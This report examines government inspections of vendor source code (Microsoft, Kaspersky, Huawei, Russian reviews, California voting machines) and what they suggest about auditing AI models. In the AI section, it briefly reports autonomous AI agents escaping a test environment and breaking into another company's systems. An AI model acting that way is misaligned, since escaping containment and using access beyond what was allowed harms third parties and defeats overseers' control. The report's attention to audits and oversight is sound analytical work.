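# Government inspection of vendors' source code, and what it shows about inspecting AI systems

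## What is source code inspection, and why do governments ask for it?

In a source code inspection, people outside the company that wrote a program read and analyze its text. Governments ask for inspections because they run ministries, elections and telephone networks on software that they did not write and usually cannot read, since many vendors keep the text secret and deliver only a machine-readable version. A state that buys such a product has to trust the vendor's account of what it contains. Sometimes it has reason not to, because the company may be careless or may answer to a rival government.

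In January 2003, Microsoft offered to let governments inspect the Windows source code. Voice of America reported at the time that many countries and international organisations had long objected that the secrecy of the code limited their use of Microsoft products, especially for sensitive information. Russia was among the first to sign up. In the announcement by Microsoft (2003), the head of Atlas, which signed for Russia, said the lack of source code was one reason Russian authorities had been reluctant to use the company's products.

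With Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, the worry was about deliberate harm. Schneier (2019) wrote in *Supply-Chain Security and Trust* that the Chinese government could require the company to install back doors (hidden ways into a system, put there on purpose) in the 5G routers it sells abroad. The government could then eavesdrop through them or take control of the routers in wartime. Buying only from domestic firms is seldom practical. Virtually every telecommunications network in the world incorporates foreign technology, according to the *1st Annual Report 2015* (2015) of the Oversight Board for the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), where Britain had Huawei's products examined.

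A government may also distrust a vendor's code when no foreign power is involved. California had spent or set aside about $450 million for new voting equipment when its Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, ordered a review in 2007 of whether the machines were secure, accurate, reliable and accessible. Blaze, a computer scientist who led one of the teams that read the code, thought systems that complex were "virtually impossible to secure reliably without broad and deep scrutiny" (Blaze, 2007).

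### Source code, build and binary

Source code is the text of a program as its programmers write and read it. Here is a very small piece, in the programming language C, which checks a PIN typed into a device:

```
int check(int entered, int stored) {
    if (entered == stored)
        return 1;
    return 0;
}
```

The five lines compare the number that the user entered with the number stored in the device, and return 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. A processor cannot run this text. Another program, a compiler, has to translate it into the processor's own instructions. The whole process that turns source code into something a device can run is the build, and people use the same word for its result. The machine-readable program that comes out is the binary. On the type of processor found in many desktop computers, the PIN checker can come out as eight bytes, written here in the usual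 notation:

```
31 C0 39 F7 0F 94 C0 C3
```

That is all the device receives. The build has removed the words "entered" and "stored", and it would also remove any comments the programmer had written to explain the code. A specialist can work out what eight bytes do, but doing the same for a product the size of an operating system takes enormous effort, because the build strips out most of what helps a person navigate the code.

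### Three questions for an inspector

A government may want to know whether the code is well made, whether it contains a back door, and whether it is the code in use. These questions are easy to confuse, but the PIN checker is enough to show how they differ.

Inspectors can check the quality of the code. The five lines don't limit the number of guesses. If nothing else in the program does, an attacker who can submit PINs automatically will guess a four-digit PIN in at most 10,000 tries. This is a vulnerability, meaning a flaw that an attacker can use, whether or not anyone intended it. California's source code reviewers looked mainly for vulnerabilities. The California Secretary of State's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2007) told them to concentrate on weaknesses that someone could exploit to alter votes, results or audit logs, or to stop people from voting.

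Now suppose that a programmer changes the second line:

```
    if (entered == stored || entered == 7391)
```

The two upright strokes mean "or", so the number 7391 now opens every device the company sells. By ordinary engineering standards the code is about as good as before, since it is short and clear and does exactly what its author wanted. An inspector who knew to look for a back door would spot this one immediately, but a competent saboteur would not write it so openly. Leaving out the limit on guesses would work nearly as well and would look like an oversight. To tell a planted flaw from an accidental one, the inspector needs evidence of intent, which the text of a program rarely provides. An inspector therefore cannot prove sabotage from a long list of vulnerabilities, or rule it out because a program is clean and well organised.

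Both inquiries concern the source code that the vendor gives the inspector, but the customer's device may be running an older version, a newer one, or one that the vendor altered on purpose. In the last case, the inspector could read the harmless five lines while the devices in the field accept 7391. Reading the source code more carefully would not reveal the difference. Someone has to show binary equivalence, which means that the installed binary matches one built from the inspected source code, with any differences explained. This is hard because two builds of the same source code can differ if the build process records the date and time or writes its output in a different order. Reproducible Builds, a project that promotes ways of removing such variation, lists both among the things that developers must control.

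Even a perfect match leaves the other two questions unanswered. A PIN checker with no limit on guesses can match its source code as exactly as a sound one, and so can the version with the extra number. The match also holds only until the next software update.

### Testing, certification and escrow

A government can learn a lot about a product without reading its source code, by giving it inputs and watching what it does. However, testers often can't try every input. Testers who type PINs into the device will find the back door only if they happen to type 7391. They could try every four-digit PIN, but not every possible forty-character password. Unlike reading source code, testing runs the real binary on real equipment, so it can reveal faults that arise only there.

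California used source code reviewers and red teams at the same time. Red teams are groups that test a system by attacking it with permission from its owner or a regulator. The reviewers and red teams passed leads to each other. Under the testing standard that the state adopted, attackers were to have the complete source code, the documentation and working machines, and were not to rule out collusion by the vendor's own staff.

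Laboratory certification has a narrower aim. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard, licensed independent laboratories evaluate particular security properties of a product, and member countries recognise one another's certificates. The current text, Common Criteria (2022), sets seven levels of assurance. At the lowest level, the laboratory checks the product against its specification and documentation. The laboratory first uses the developer's implementation at the fourth level, where the analysis draws on "a subset of the implementation".

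Such a certificate means that the evaluators worked carefully and in good faith, not that the product is suitable or secure, as the University of Texas lecture *Common Criteria Evaluations* points out. Governments seem to have understood the difference. Windows 2000 had held a Common Criteria certificate for only three months when Microsoft opened the Windows code to governments, and Microsoft presented the new access as a step beyond certification.

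Escrow stores the code but does not require anyone to read it. The vendor deposits its source code with a third party that has no financial interest in the vendor. Under the California Secretary of State's *California Code of Regulations*, no county may use a voting system unless the vendor has placed its source code in an approved facility, along with complete instructions for building it. The deposit creates a record of every version and allows a county to keep using its machines if the vendor stops maintaining them. But the regulations do not require the escrow company to verify what it has received.

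In 2007, the vendor ES&S missed the deadline for handing over the code of InkaVote, a voting system used in Los Angeles County, so Bowen's office went to the escrow facility for it. *Questions persist about California vote system review* (Zambon, 2007) reported that the deputy secretary of state then announced that the code in escrow differed from the code the state had certified the year before. ES&S attributed the difference to a typographical error. Whatever the cause, the escrow deposit had not guaranteed that the state held the right code.

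### Four arrangements

Governments and vendors have settled the terms of inspection in very different ways. Microsoft volunteered its code for inspection, and its programme now includes more than 40 countries and international organisations, represented by over 100 agencies, according to Microsoft's *Government Security Program*. Officials can read selected code through a read-only web portal or visit a transparency centre, a secure room where a vendor lets approved visitors read its source code.

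Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, also volunteered, though under more pressure. In October 2017, after the US Department of Homeland Security had banned federal agencies from using its products over alleged ties to Russian intelligence, it promised an outside review of its code and three transparency centres (Fortune, 2017). The first centre opened in Zurich in 2018. Kaspersky lets visitors rebuild the software from source and compare the result with the public version. It refuses entry to intelligence and law enforcement agencies with a mandate or capability for offensive cyber operations, which may exclude some of a government's most capable inspectors.

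California initiated its review of voting systems itself. State law and many of the vendors' certification agreements allowed the Secretary of State to review the systems at any time and charge the vendors for it, and a vendor that declined could lose its certification. The Secretary of State put the cost at $1.8 million, with $760,000 from federal election funds and most of the rest expected from the vendors.

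The British arrangement with Huawei, which the company and the government agreed on in 2010, falls somewhere between an offer and an order. Huawei owned the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) and paid for all of it. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, led for the government and sponsored the staff's security clearances. GCHQ's cyber security arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), chose which products to analyse, and the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) insisted that neither law nor contract should constrain that choice.

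| | Microsoft | California | Huawei (HCSEC) | Kaspersky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 2003 to the present | 2007 | From 2010 | Announced 2017; first centre 2018 |
| Basis of access | Vendor's offer | State compulsion | Agreement between vendor and government | Vendor's offer |
| Inspectors | Agencies of participating governments | Specialists from universities and private companies, led by the University of California | Staff of a Huawei-owned centre, with British security clearance | Government regulators and business customers |
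| Who paid | Microsoft charges governments no fee | Vendors and federal election funds | Huawei | Kaspersky provides the premises and expert help |
| Published | Each government decides whether to disclose that it takes part | Reports on each system's code, documents and resistance to attack; a report on accessibility; the state's decisions | Annual Oversight Board reports, 2015 to 2021 | List of centres and of what visitors may examine |

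What outsiders can learn from the four depends largely on the last row. California's and Britain's arrangements include publication, so most of the detailed evidence about what inspectors find comes from voting machines and Huawei's network equipment. The public knows about the two vendor-run programmes mainly from the vendors' descriptions.

### The question about AI

Like buyers of Windows or Huawei's routers, governments that use a company's AI model rely on a product they cannot see into. An AI company has source code, as any software firm does, but what its model does depends on the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Nobody wrote those numbers, and nobody can read them the way a programmer reads source code.

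Black-box access lets an inspector only send a model inputs and see its outputs, while white-box access also lets them examine the model's weights and internal activity and run experiments on them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares black-box access to judging software without reading or modifying its source code. However, the paper classifies source code as background information, along with training data and documentation, rather than as part of white-box access. An inspector with the right to read all of an AI company's code could therefore still have no access to the model itself.

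Outsiders usually get much less than that. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes an external regulator called in after an incident as the standard example of an investigator with only black-box access. Auditors want more access, but companies resist, citing trade secrets and privacy.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes how narrow the terms of an external investigation can be, even after a serious incident. Autonomous OpenAI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only external investigation, three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

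A law could compel much deeper inspection than this, as California's did for voting machines. Whether deeper inspection would be worthwhile depends on what governments learned when vendors gave them access to source code, whether the vendors then fixed the faults found, and how much of that experience applies to a product whose most important part is a trained model.

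## What do governments learn from Microsoft's source code programme?

Microsoft called its offer of January 2003 the Government Security Program. Russia and NATO had both signed, and Microsoft was in talks with more than 20 countries. Britain joined later that month, and China followed in February, as Evers (2003) reported in *China next to get access to Microsoft source code*.

Competition was probably one of the motives. Governments were taking an interest in Linux, an operating system whose source code anyone may read, change and share. Galli (2003), in *Microsoft Launches Government Security Program*, described the offer as an attempt to counter that interest. The German government had said the previous June that it would standardise on Linux, and its interior minister argued that an alternative to Windows made the state a more independent customer. Craig Mundie, Microsoft's chief technology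 officer, did not mention Linux at the launch, so the motive is Galli's inference. However, Route Fifty's *Microsoft to let national governments review source code* reported that governments could join without using Windows, which supports the inference because it suggests Microsoft hoped to win new customers as well as reassure existing ones.

Microsoft also had reasons unrelated to Linux. It had let universities read its source code for more than ten years, and had licensed the code to some customers since 2001. Its products had a poor reputation for security, and in 2002 its developers had stopped writing new code for six weeks to look for problems in existing code. Microsoft also had a large investment to protect in China, where it planned to spend $750 million from 2003 to 2005, according to Internet News' *Gates Lets China Peek Through Windows*. It wanted the Chinese government's help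 against piracy.

Microsoft's programme met only part of the demand for open source. Participants could read the code of Windows 2000, Windows XP and Server 2003, but the terms forbade them to alter, recompile or disclose it. A government that found a flaw in Windows could only report it to Microsoft and wait for a fix, whereas with Linux it could repair the flaw and build its own version.

### The response to the surveillance disclosures

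In 2013, press reports based on leaked documents alleged that governments were secretly intercepting data as it travelled between technology companies' data centres. The reports gave foreign customers a new reason to wonder what American software contained. That December, Microsoft's general counsel promised a network of transparency centres in Europe, the Americas and Asia, where governments could "confirm there are no back doors" (Smith, 2013, *Protecting customer data from government snooping*).

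That was more than source code inspection can deliver, since a planted flaw can look like an accident. Inspection also had little to do with the interception in the news. An agency that taps the cable between two data centres doesn't need a back door in Windows, and reading Windows code wouldn't reveal the tap. Smith's other two promises, to encrypt more data and to challenge secret legal orders in court, addressed that problem more directly.

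The first centre opened in 2014 at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond. The second opened in Brussels in June 2015, when 42 agencies from 23 governments belonged to the programme, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Opens Transparency Center in Europe*. The number of agencies has since more than doubled. Fortune (2016) reported that a third centre had opened in Beijing, amid worries that China might copy the technology or use the code to improve its spying. A few weeks later, Fortune (2016) reported a fourth in Singapore.

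Microsoft has given inconsistent figures for the number of centres since then. In November 2024, its *Program Overview* twice listed four centres, in the United States, Singapore, Brazil and Ireland, and once listed five, adding China. *Transparency Centers* listed only the four at that time. The most recent figure, from the programme's main web page in February 2026, is also four, but the page does not name the locations. Brussels no longer appears in any of these lists, and Beijing is missing from most of them. Microsoft does not explain either change.

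### What a participant gets

To join, an agency must belong to a national or federal government, have the authority to sign for that government, use what it asks for, and be able to protect Microsoft's confidential information. International organisations can also join. California's Secretary of State would not qualify, being a state official. Microsoft excluded countries under American trade embargoes from the start, and it considered each country's laws and its record on intellectual property. Mundie said in 2003 that about 60 countries were eligible.

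The agency then signs an agreement. With Microsoft's approval, it can bring in other agencies from the same country under the same agreement, but takes responsibility for their compliance. Members choose from four services, two of which involve no source code. In one of these, Microsoft supplies technical documents and meetings with its engineers, and in the other it exchanges information about threats and vulnerabilities. The other two services give access to source code, one online and one at a transparency centre, and have further eligibility requirements that Microsoft mentions but does not list.

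Microsoft typically requires inspectors to review source code online before they visit a centre. They use a read-only web portal, called Code Center Premium, to search and browse the source code for Windows, Office, SharePoint, Exchange and SQL Server. Microsoft suggests that agencies use the portal to understand how a feature works, review the company's coding practices, or look for vulnerabilities.

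A visit lasts between one day and two weeks. The inspectors work on a private network with its own servers. They have a search engine for source code, Microsoft's programming software, and a disassembler and decompiler, which turn a binary back into something closer to readable code. They can bring other tools if Microsoft approves them.

Windows has tens of millions of lines of code. In a two-week visit, someone who read 1,000 lines an hour for ten eight-hour working days would read 80,000 lines, well under 1 percent of the total. Even a large team could not read the whole product in one visit, so agencies do better to arrive with a narrow question.

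Microsoft's examples of what agencies can do at its centres are narrow. One is to inspect the source code of the random number generators. Encryption software makes its keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. That makes the generator an attractive place for a back door, and it is small enough to study closely. Agencies can also examine the code that secures internet connections, or prepare to add their country's own cryptography to Windows. They can go through the build process with Microsoft and compare individual binaries with the ones it ships, which helps to show whether the inspected code is the code in use, at least for the files they check.

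Microsoft does not state in its public description of the centres whether visitors may leave with notes, test results or written findings. The 2003 terms barred participants from disclosing the code, and Galli noted that the licence contained other restrictions Microsoft had not made public.

The terms for reporting flaws are clearer, at least for Britain. When the British government joined, Microsoft (2003) announced that British agencies could inspect the code line by line, simulate threats and assess vulnerabilities. In return, it asked only for an exchange of information "at the agencies' discretion". An agency that found a vulnerability could therefore choose whether to report it to Microsoft.

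### What outsiders cannot judge

Microsoft's web pages about the programme do not mention any vulnerability that a participant found, any fix that followed, or any government that rejected a product after reading its code. Even membership can be secret. In 2003, Microsoft would not say whether the United States had joined.

This silence has several possible explanations. The inspectors may have found little, or they may have found serious flaws that Microsoft repaired in its ordinary updates without saying who had reported them. They may also have found flaws and kept them for their own intelligence services. Outsiders cannot tell which of these happened. The membership figures do not help, because an agency that signed the agreement and never opened the portal counts the same as one that sends a team every year.

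The secrecy also limits who benefits. A participating ministry can act on what its own inspectors learn, but a hospital, a company or a non-member government learns only that others could inspect the code.

China's later purchases give some idea of how access to source code affected Microsoft's sales. China had access to Windows code from 2003 and a transparency centre in Beijing from 2016. Microsoft also produced a special edition of Windows 10 for the Chinese government, which several agencies adopted. But new procurement guidelines in 2017 favoured "safe and reliable" services, and the government has not accepted any foreign operating system as compliant, according to The Standard's *Microsoft retreats in China*. Of six official procurement guides published between December 2023 and May 2026, five recommended no Microsoft products, and the sixth attached extra conditions to the special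 edition.

The article attributes Microsoft's difficulties to the loss of trust between Washington and Beijing and to the improving quality of Chinese software. It does not connect them to anything inspectors found in the code. If the article is right, years of access to the source code did not overcome the objection that Microsoft is an American company.

### When the inspector may be an attacker

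Knowing about a vulnerability is as useful for breaking into a system as for repairing it, so a vendor that opens its code to a government may be helping that government attack the vendor's other customers.

American diplomats had this worry about Microsoft's programme by 2009. The China Information Technology Security Center had signed the agreement, and its commercial spin-off, Topsec, also gained access to the Windows code. In a cable that WikiLeaks later published, the diplomats wrote of a "strong possibility" that China was using private companies' talent to strengthen its ability to attack and defend computer networks. The Register's *Chinese hackers 'slurped 50 MB of US gov email'* (2010) took the cable to mean that China may have used the source code to develop attacks on Windows. But the passage quoted in Redmond Channel Partner's *China Hacks Described in Secret U.S. Cables* (2010)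 is about recruiting skilled people and does not link any attack to the code. Microsoft replied that participants read the code in a managed and audited environment.

Russia's reviews have a more detailed public record because Russian regulators publish some of their certifications. Two agencies ask to see Western source code before they approve products for sale. They are the FSB, the security service that the United States accuses of hacking the 2016 presidential campaign, and FSTEC, a defence agency that counters cyber espionage. *More Tech Giants Are Bowing to Russian Demands for Security Secrets*, by Reuters (2017), reports that FSTEC reviewed the code of 13 Western products from 1996 to 2013, and carried out 28 reviews in the three years before June 2017.

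Vendors that refuse a review can wait indefinitely for approval, and the market was then expected to be worth $18.4 billion a year. Cisco, IBM, SAP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and McAfee agreed to reviews. Reuters (2017) reported in *Tech Giants Have Been Lobbying to Soften a Ban* that American technology firms were also lobbying Washington in January 2017 to soften a ban on dealing with the FSB.

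American officials were most alarmed by Russia's review of ArcSight, an HPE program that warns analysts when their computers may be under attack. Much of the US military relied on ArcSight, including on a network for classified information, so an attacker who could disable it might go undetected. Reuters' *HP Enterprise Let Russia Scrutinize Cyberdefense System Used by Pentagon* (2017) revealed that Echelon, a Russian testing company with close military ties, had reviewed the source code for FSTEC in 2016. HPE had not disclosed the review to the Pentagon agency that maintains the military's networks, and military contracts did not specifically require it to. The agency had not required its own source code review before buying ArcSight, and it generally did not require one for off-the-shelf software.

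Russia wanted to make sure that American intelligence had not hidden spy tools in the program. Rosenzweig (2017), in *Source Code Review for Thee... But Not For Me*, called this purpose "reasonable-sounding", and Smith gave much the same purpose for Microsoft's centres. HPE said the review had found no back doors.

### Do controlled rooms solve the problem?

The vendors replied that Russia's inspectors worked only in secure rooms under the vendors' supervision, where they could not copy or alter anything. HPE held its review at one of its research centres outside Russia. SAP banned recording devices and even pencils. Cisco said it searched its code for vulnerabilities before letting anyone else see it.

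Such rules protect the vendor's intellectual property well, but they do much less to stop an inspector from learning about a flaw. An inspector can remember without notes that a PIN checker sets no limit on guesses. Most real vulnerabilities are more complicated, but an expert may still be able to memorise enough to find the weak point again from outside. Steve Quane, an executive at the security company Trend Micro, told Reuters that letting people look at source code "for a minute" was "incredibly dangerous", and that his company employed people who could spot exploitable flaws that quickly (*Tech firms let Russia probe software widely used by US government*, 2018).

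The Russian reviewer Echelon found vulnerabilities in half of the foreign and Russian software it reviewed, according to a 2014 research paper by its directors. Its president, Alexey Markov, said he had to report vulnerabilities to the Russian government, but did so only after alerting the developer and getting its permission. That gives the developer a chance to prepare a fix, but a fix protects only the customers who install it, and Reuters noted that government systems can take decades to upgrade.

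By early 2018, several vendors had decided that the Russian market was not worth the risk:

| Vendor | Product | Russian review | Vendor's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec | Endpoint Protection | 2012 | Stopped all government source code reviews in 2016 |
| McAfee | Security Information and Event Management | 2015 | Announced in 2017 that it would stop government-mandated reviews |
| HPE, later Micro Focus | ArcSight | 2016 | Micro Focus sharply restricted reviews in late 2017 |
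| SAP | HANA | 2016 | Defended reviews in its own supervised facility |
| Trend Micro | TippingPoint | None | Refused |

Symantec objected to the inspectors more than to inspection itself. It said one of the laboratories was not independent enough of the Russian state, and it decided not to use any laboratory that had ties to a foreign government or earned most of its revenue from government-mandated testing. It accepted that it would do "minimal business" in Russia as a result.

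Reuters published three investigations, two in 2017 and one in January 2018, and found no attack that anyone could trace to one of these reviews. Some security experts told Reuters that hackers were more likely to get in by other routes. Alan Paller, founder of a training institute for security analysts, pointed out that an attacker who knew of a flaw in ArcSight would still have to get past firewalls and other defences to reach it.

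The lack of a known case suggests that these reviews have not been an obvious source of attacks, but it does not rule out that they have contributed to one. Investigators can often identify the vulnerability an attacker used, but they can rarely find out how the attacker learned of it. A state that found the flaw while reviewing code in a vendor's secure room would have every reason to hide that.

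EFF, an American digital rights group, thought the alarm was misplaced. It argued that code review is ordinary security practice, that software that relies on secrecy for its safety is poorly protected, and that the world needs more review. It also opposed trade agreements that forbid governments to demand source code. The argument for more review is strongest for open-source software, where anyone who finds a flaw can warn everyone else. It is weaker when a single government reads the code in private, because that government may learn of a flaw that other users have no chance to discover. The risk to those users then depends largely on whether the inspectors must report what they find, and to whom.

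### The American disclosure rule

The US government required vendors to disclose foreign reviews of their source code but did not ban them. In December 2017, the Pentagon told Senator Jeanne Shaheen that reviews by Russia and China might help those countries find vulnerabilities, and that it was considering whether to make vendors disclose such reviews. Congress then wrote the requirement into section 1655 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019.

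The law prohibits the Department of Defense from buying information technology, cybersecurity products, industrial control systems or weapon systems unless the vendor makes certain disclosures, which the department summarised in the Federal Register (2024). For products developed specially for the department, the vendor must say whether it has let any foreign government review the code since August 12, 2013, or is obliged to. For other products that the department uses or intends to use, the duty covers only reviews by governments on a special list. If a disclosure reveals a risk to national security, the Secretary of Defense must act to reduce it, and can attach conditions to the purchase.

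The department took more than six years to propose detailed regulations, and its draft of November 2024 goes well beyond the law. The law firm Steptoe's *DoD Proposes New Rules Requiring Disclosure of Foreign Access to Software Code* explains that vendors of ordinary commercial products would have to report access by any foreign government and by foreign individuals and companies. Many vendors may not have records of such access going back to 2013. Inside Government Contracts' *Department of Defense Publishes Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024) points out that the draft would apply equally to companies based outside the United States. The department estimated that about 12,400 bidders a year would have to comply.

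The draft would cover Microsoft's programme, since the Pentagon uses Windows and dozens of foreign governments can read the Windows source code. Microsoft would have to tell the Pentagon that those governments had access, but not what their inspectors found.

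## What did California find when it inspected voting machine code?

California counties may use only voting systems that the Secretary of State has approved. The Secretary must review approved systems periodically and can withdraw approval from any that prove defective, obsolete or otherwise unacceptable. Debra Bowen, who became Secretary in January 2007, therefore had much more power over vendors than the governments in Microsoft's programme had. A company that refused her risked losing every customer in the state.

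California Secretary of State Bowen's January 2008 order, *Conditional Approval of Election Systems and Software Inka Vote Plus*, describes how she used this power. On March 26, 2007, she gave the vendor ES&S 30 days to deliver a working copy of its InkaVote Plus system, the source code for all its software, and payment for reviewing the code. Zambon reported that she gave the other vendors the same deadline.

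Bowen also faced a legal deadline. Withdrawing approval could affect only elections held at least six months later, as Government Technology explained. The state had recently moved its presidential primary up to February 5, 2008, so Bowen had to decide by the first days of August to affect it. Because that date was fixed, every late delivery left less time for the review.

| Date in 2007 | Event |
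|---|---|
| March 22 | Bowen publishes draft criteria for comment |
| March 26 | Vendors receive 30 days' notice to deliver code and equipment |
| May 31 | The university researchers start work |
| June 7 | Sequoia's source code reaches its reviewers |
| June 26 | ES&S delivers the last items for InkaVote Plus |
| July 13 | Diebold's technical documents reach the documentation team |
| July 20 | The review ends |
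| July 27 | The state publishes the red team reports |
| July 30 | Bowen holds a public hearing |
| August 2 | The state publishes the source code reports |
| August 3 | Bowen announces her decisions |

### The vendor that delivered late

ES&S did not agree to take part until June 25, and Bowen judged that it delivered everything too late for testing. On August 3 she withdrew approval of InkaVote Plus without alleging any flaw in it. She ruled that ES&S had made the system unacceptable by preventing the review, and that it had broken the conditions of the 2006 approval.

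Conny McCormack, the Los Angeles County clerk, called this a double standard. She said Diebold and Hart had also sent their code weeks after the deadline, on June 8 and June 15, and had faced no consequences. But the teams still had time to examine those two systems, and had none left for InkaVote Plus.

When ES&S finally complied, Bowen could no longer use the university teams. She hired a consultancy, which gave the code review and attack testing to atsec, a security company. The reviewers found that ES&S had protected a master key with a very weak cipher of its own design and had relied on a checksum to detect tampering, although that type of checksum catches only accidental errors. The testers removed the seals with household chemicals and opened a lock with a common office item. They then altered the election data so that the machine no longer warned voters who had chosen too many candidates.

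Bowen approved InkaVote Plus again in January 2008, but only for the way the county and city of Los Angeles used it. They used it to check ballots for mistakes and to print ballots for voters who used an audio unit, but not to record or count official votes.

### Who inspected the code, and under what rules

The state contracted with the University of California to run the main review. Matt Bishop, a computer scientist at its Davis campus, supervised the red teams and the accessibility study. David Wagner of Berkeley supervised the source code and documentation teams. According to *California voting systems code review now released* (Blaze, 2007), 42 researchers took part. The California Secretary of State (2007) wanted some of them to be security experts who had never worked on voting systems, so that they would look at the machines afresh.

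The three systems came from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. They served 43 of the state's 58 counties and 9 million of its 15.7 million registered voters, according to UC Santa Barbara. Each combined electronic voting machines and ballot scanners with software at county headquarters that prepared the ballots and added up the votes. Separate teams read each system's source code, attacked its equipment and studied its documents, and another team examined accessibility for all three.

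The state let the reviewers take the code away from the vendors' premises under strict conditions. *Source Code Review of the Sequoia Voting System* (Blaze, Cordero and colleagues, 2007) describes a room at Berkeley with a monitored alarm, a safe for the disk drives, and a lock that the building's master key did not open. Its computers had no connection to any outside network. The team had the code for about six weeks, while Microsoft's visitors get at most two weeks. The team destroyed all its copies at the end.

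The red teams worked in Sacramento, where the voting equipment was. Up to 40 members of the public could watch them through four cameras, with the sound off to protect the vendors' secrets. Even Bowen could not enter the room without an escort.

The teams split their findings between public and confidential reports. The public report on Sequoia uses numbered markers in place of file names, function names and line numbers, which appear only in a separate annex. The red teams also kept their detailed list of attacks confidential. Bishop and Wagner (2007) wrote in *Risks of E-voting* that the public reports had to convey how deep the problems went without giving attackers a "road map".

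Bowen held her hearing before releasing the source code reports, which caused some confusion. Freedom to Tinker's *Where are the California E-Voting Reports?* (2007) complained that many newspapers had mistaken the red team reports for the complete results. Gideon's *Only Three-Quarters Of the Review Reports Have Been Released* (2007) reported that the documentation reports were still unpublished on September 11, more than five weeks after the decisions. The state eventually published them.

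### What the code readers found

All three source code teams found serious weaknesses. Sequoia's system was the largest, with more than 800,000 lines in ten programming languages, and its worst failures involved cryptography. Blaze and colleagues wrote that they "could not find a single instance of correctly used cryptography" that did the job it was apparently meant to do. Wagner's *Report on the California top-to-bottom review* showed that one method of "encrypting" a password just added three letters to the end of it.

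Sequoia had also written nearly all its secret keys into the software and apparently used the same keys for every customer. Anyone who took a machine apart, in California or elsewhere, could learn the keys that protected elections in every California county using the system.

The county software had 615 checkboxes for what each type of user was permitted to do. But only the program on the user's own computer enforced these permissions, so a user who connected directly to the central database could change anything in it, including the votes.

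Hart's main problem was its network design. *Source Code Review of the Hart InterCivic Voting System* (Inguva, Rescorla and colleagues, 2007) found that most components treated anything connected to them as genuine Hart equipment. A voter could plug into an exposed cable at the polling place and take over voting machines, and a poll worker could use the management connections to replace their software. Hart had built these features in deliberately, but attackers could use them in ways it never intended. The team also found that a compromised voting machine could take over the county program that checked voting machines for tampering.

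Diebold's software had a longer history of public criticism. Researchers had published vulnerabilities in it in 2003 and 2006, and the company said it had fixed them. Rubin, who had worked on the 2003 study, pointed out in *California source code study results* (2007) that the reviewers had found dozens more in the supposedly repaired code. One of the passwords was "diebold". The touchscreen machines stored votes in the order people cast them, each with a time stamp, so anyone who noted the order of voters could work out how they had voted.

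Bishop and Wagner found the flaws "surprisingly similar" across the three companies, which suggests a common cause. They blamed the market and its regulators, because vendors build what buyers demand and the rules allow. Blaze was struck by how ordinary the mistakes were. He wrote that a well-hidden, deliberate back door would have been almost impossible to detect, but also "largely superfluous", because an attacker already had so many other ways in.

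### From a line of code to an election result

One of the Diebold flaws on Wagner's slides takes up only a few lines of code. The program reserved memory for only one character, then copied the name of a file on a memory card, along with its folder name, into that space. The text was always too long, so the rest spilled into neighbouring memory.

Programmers call this a buffer overflow. The neighbouring memory may hold information about what the program should do next. An attacker who controls the text can sometimes overwrite that information and make the machine run the attacker's own instructions. The reviewers found several such errors in the Diebold code that read memory cards.

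Diebold's polling places and county headquarters exchanged data on memory cards, so a flaw in one machine could affect a whole county. Wagner described an attack that begins when someone puts malicious data on a single card. On election night, officials load the results from that card at headquarters, and the data infects the county's computers. Before the next election, those computers prepare the cards for every polling place, and the cards infect the voting machines.

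After that, the attacker controls the software that records the votes. One skilled person with temporary access to a single machine could plausibly do all this, according to the Diebold source code report, as quoted in Techdirt's *Even More Trouble For E-Voting Firms* (2007).

The red team that attacked Sequoia's touchscreen machines built malicious software that counted votes correctly during the official accuracy test before the election and changed them on election day (Vigna, Kemmerer and colleagues, *Security Evaluation of the Sequoia Voting System*). The machine printed a paper record for the voter to check. If a voter noticed a wrong name, the software let them correct it and then stopped changing votes for a while. If enough voters did not check their printouts, a manual count of the paper would not have revealed the fraud.

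### What each team missed

The code readers and the red team examined Sequoia's system at the same time and often found the same weaknesses, but each also found things the other had not.

The red team reported that no cryptographic signature protected the cartridges that carried votes to headquarters. The code readers found that the existing protection failed because Sequoia's function for authenticating the cartridges with a secret key ignored the key. They also found that someone with one cartridge could use it to add votes to every other precinct when officials loaded it, and that the county software did not check whether vote totals were negative. A reader can see that a check is missing, but a tester would have to guess that such errors existed before trying to trigger them.

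The code readers had no voting machines at Berkeley and little access to those in Sacramento. The red team could see that the seals, as Sequoia's own representatives had attached them, were easy to bypass, and that only a few screws protected other critical parts. It also devised an attack that relied more on human behaviour than on code, in which the machine displayed a message thanking the voter, waited for them to leave, then marked the paper record as void and cast a different vote. The red team ran most of its attacks from start to finish, while the Hart code readers had tested only parts of their most damaging attack when time ran out.

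None of the red team's attacks on Sequoia required source code. The team extracted the binary from a machine, analysed it, and modified it directly. Source code therefore seems to have been more useful for explaining the flaws and judging how widespread they were than for proving that someone could break in.

The code readers did not read all of Sequoia's code, either. Blaze and colleagues estimated that a trained engineer can inspect about 100 lines an hour, so the eight of them would have needed more than a year to finish. They chose the parts most important to security, and moved on from a protection once they had strong evidence that an attacker could defeat it. They warned that this method was especially unlikely to find a well-hidden back door. They also did not check that the code they read matched the software in the machines.

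These limits matter less because the teams found so much. A few serious flaws are enough to show that a system is insecure, even if the reviewers read only a fraction of the code. Finding nothing in six weeks would have been only weak evidence that the system was safe.

### Why federal testing had missed the flaws

All three systems had already passed federal testing. Private laboratories, called Independent Testing Authorities, had examined them against the voluntary federal standards of 2002, and California had then certified them. County officials trusted this process. When a reporter asked McCormack about a contingency plan in case InkaVote Plus lost its approval, she said she did not need one: "We have a federally certified system."

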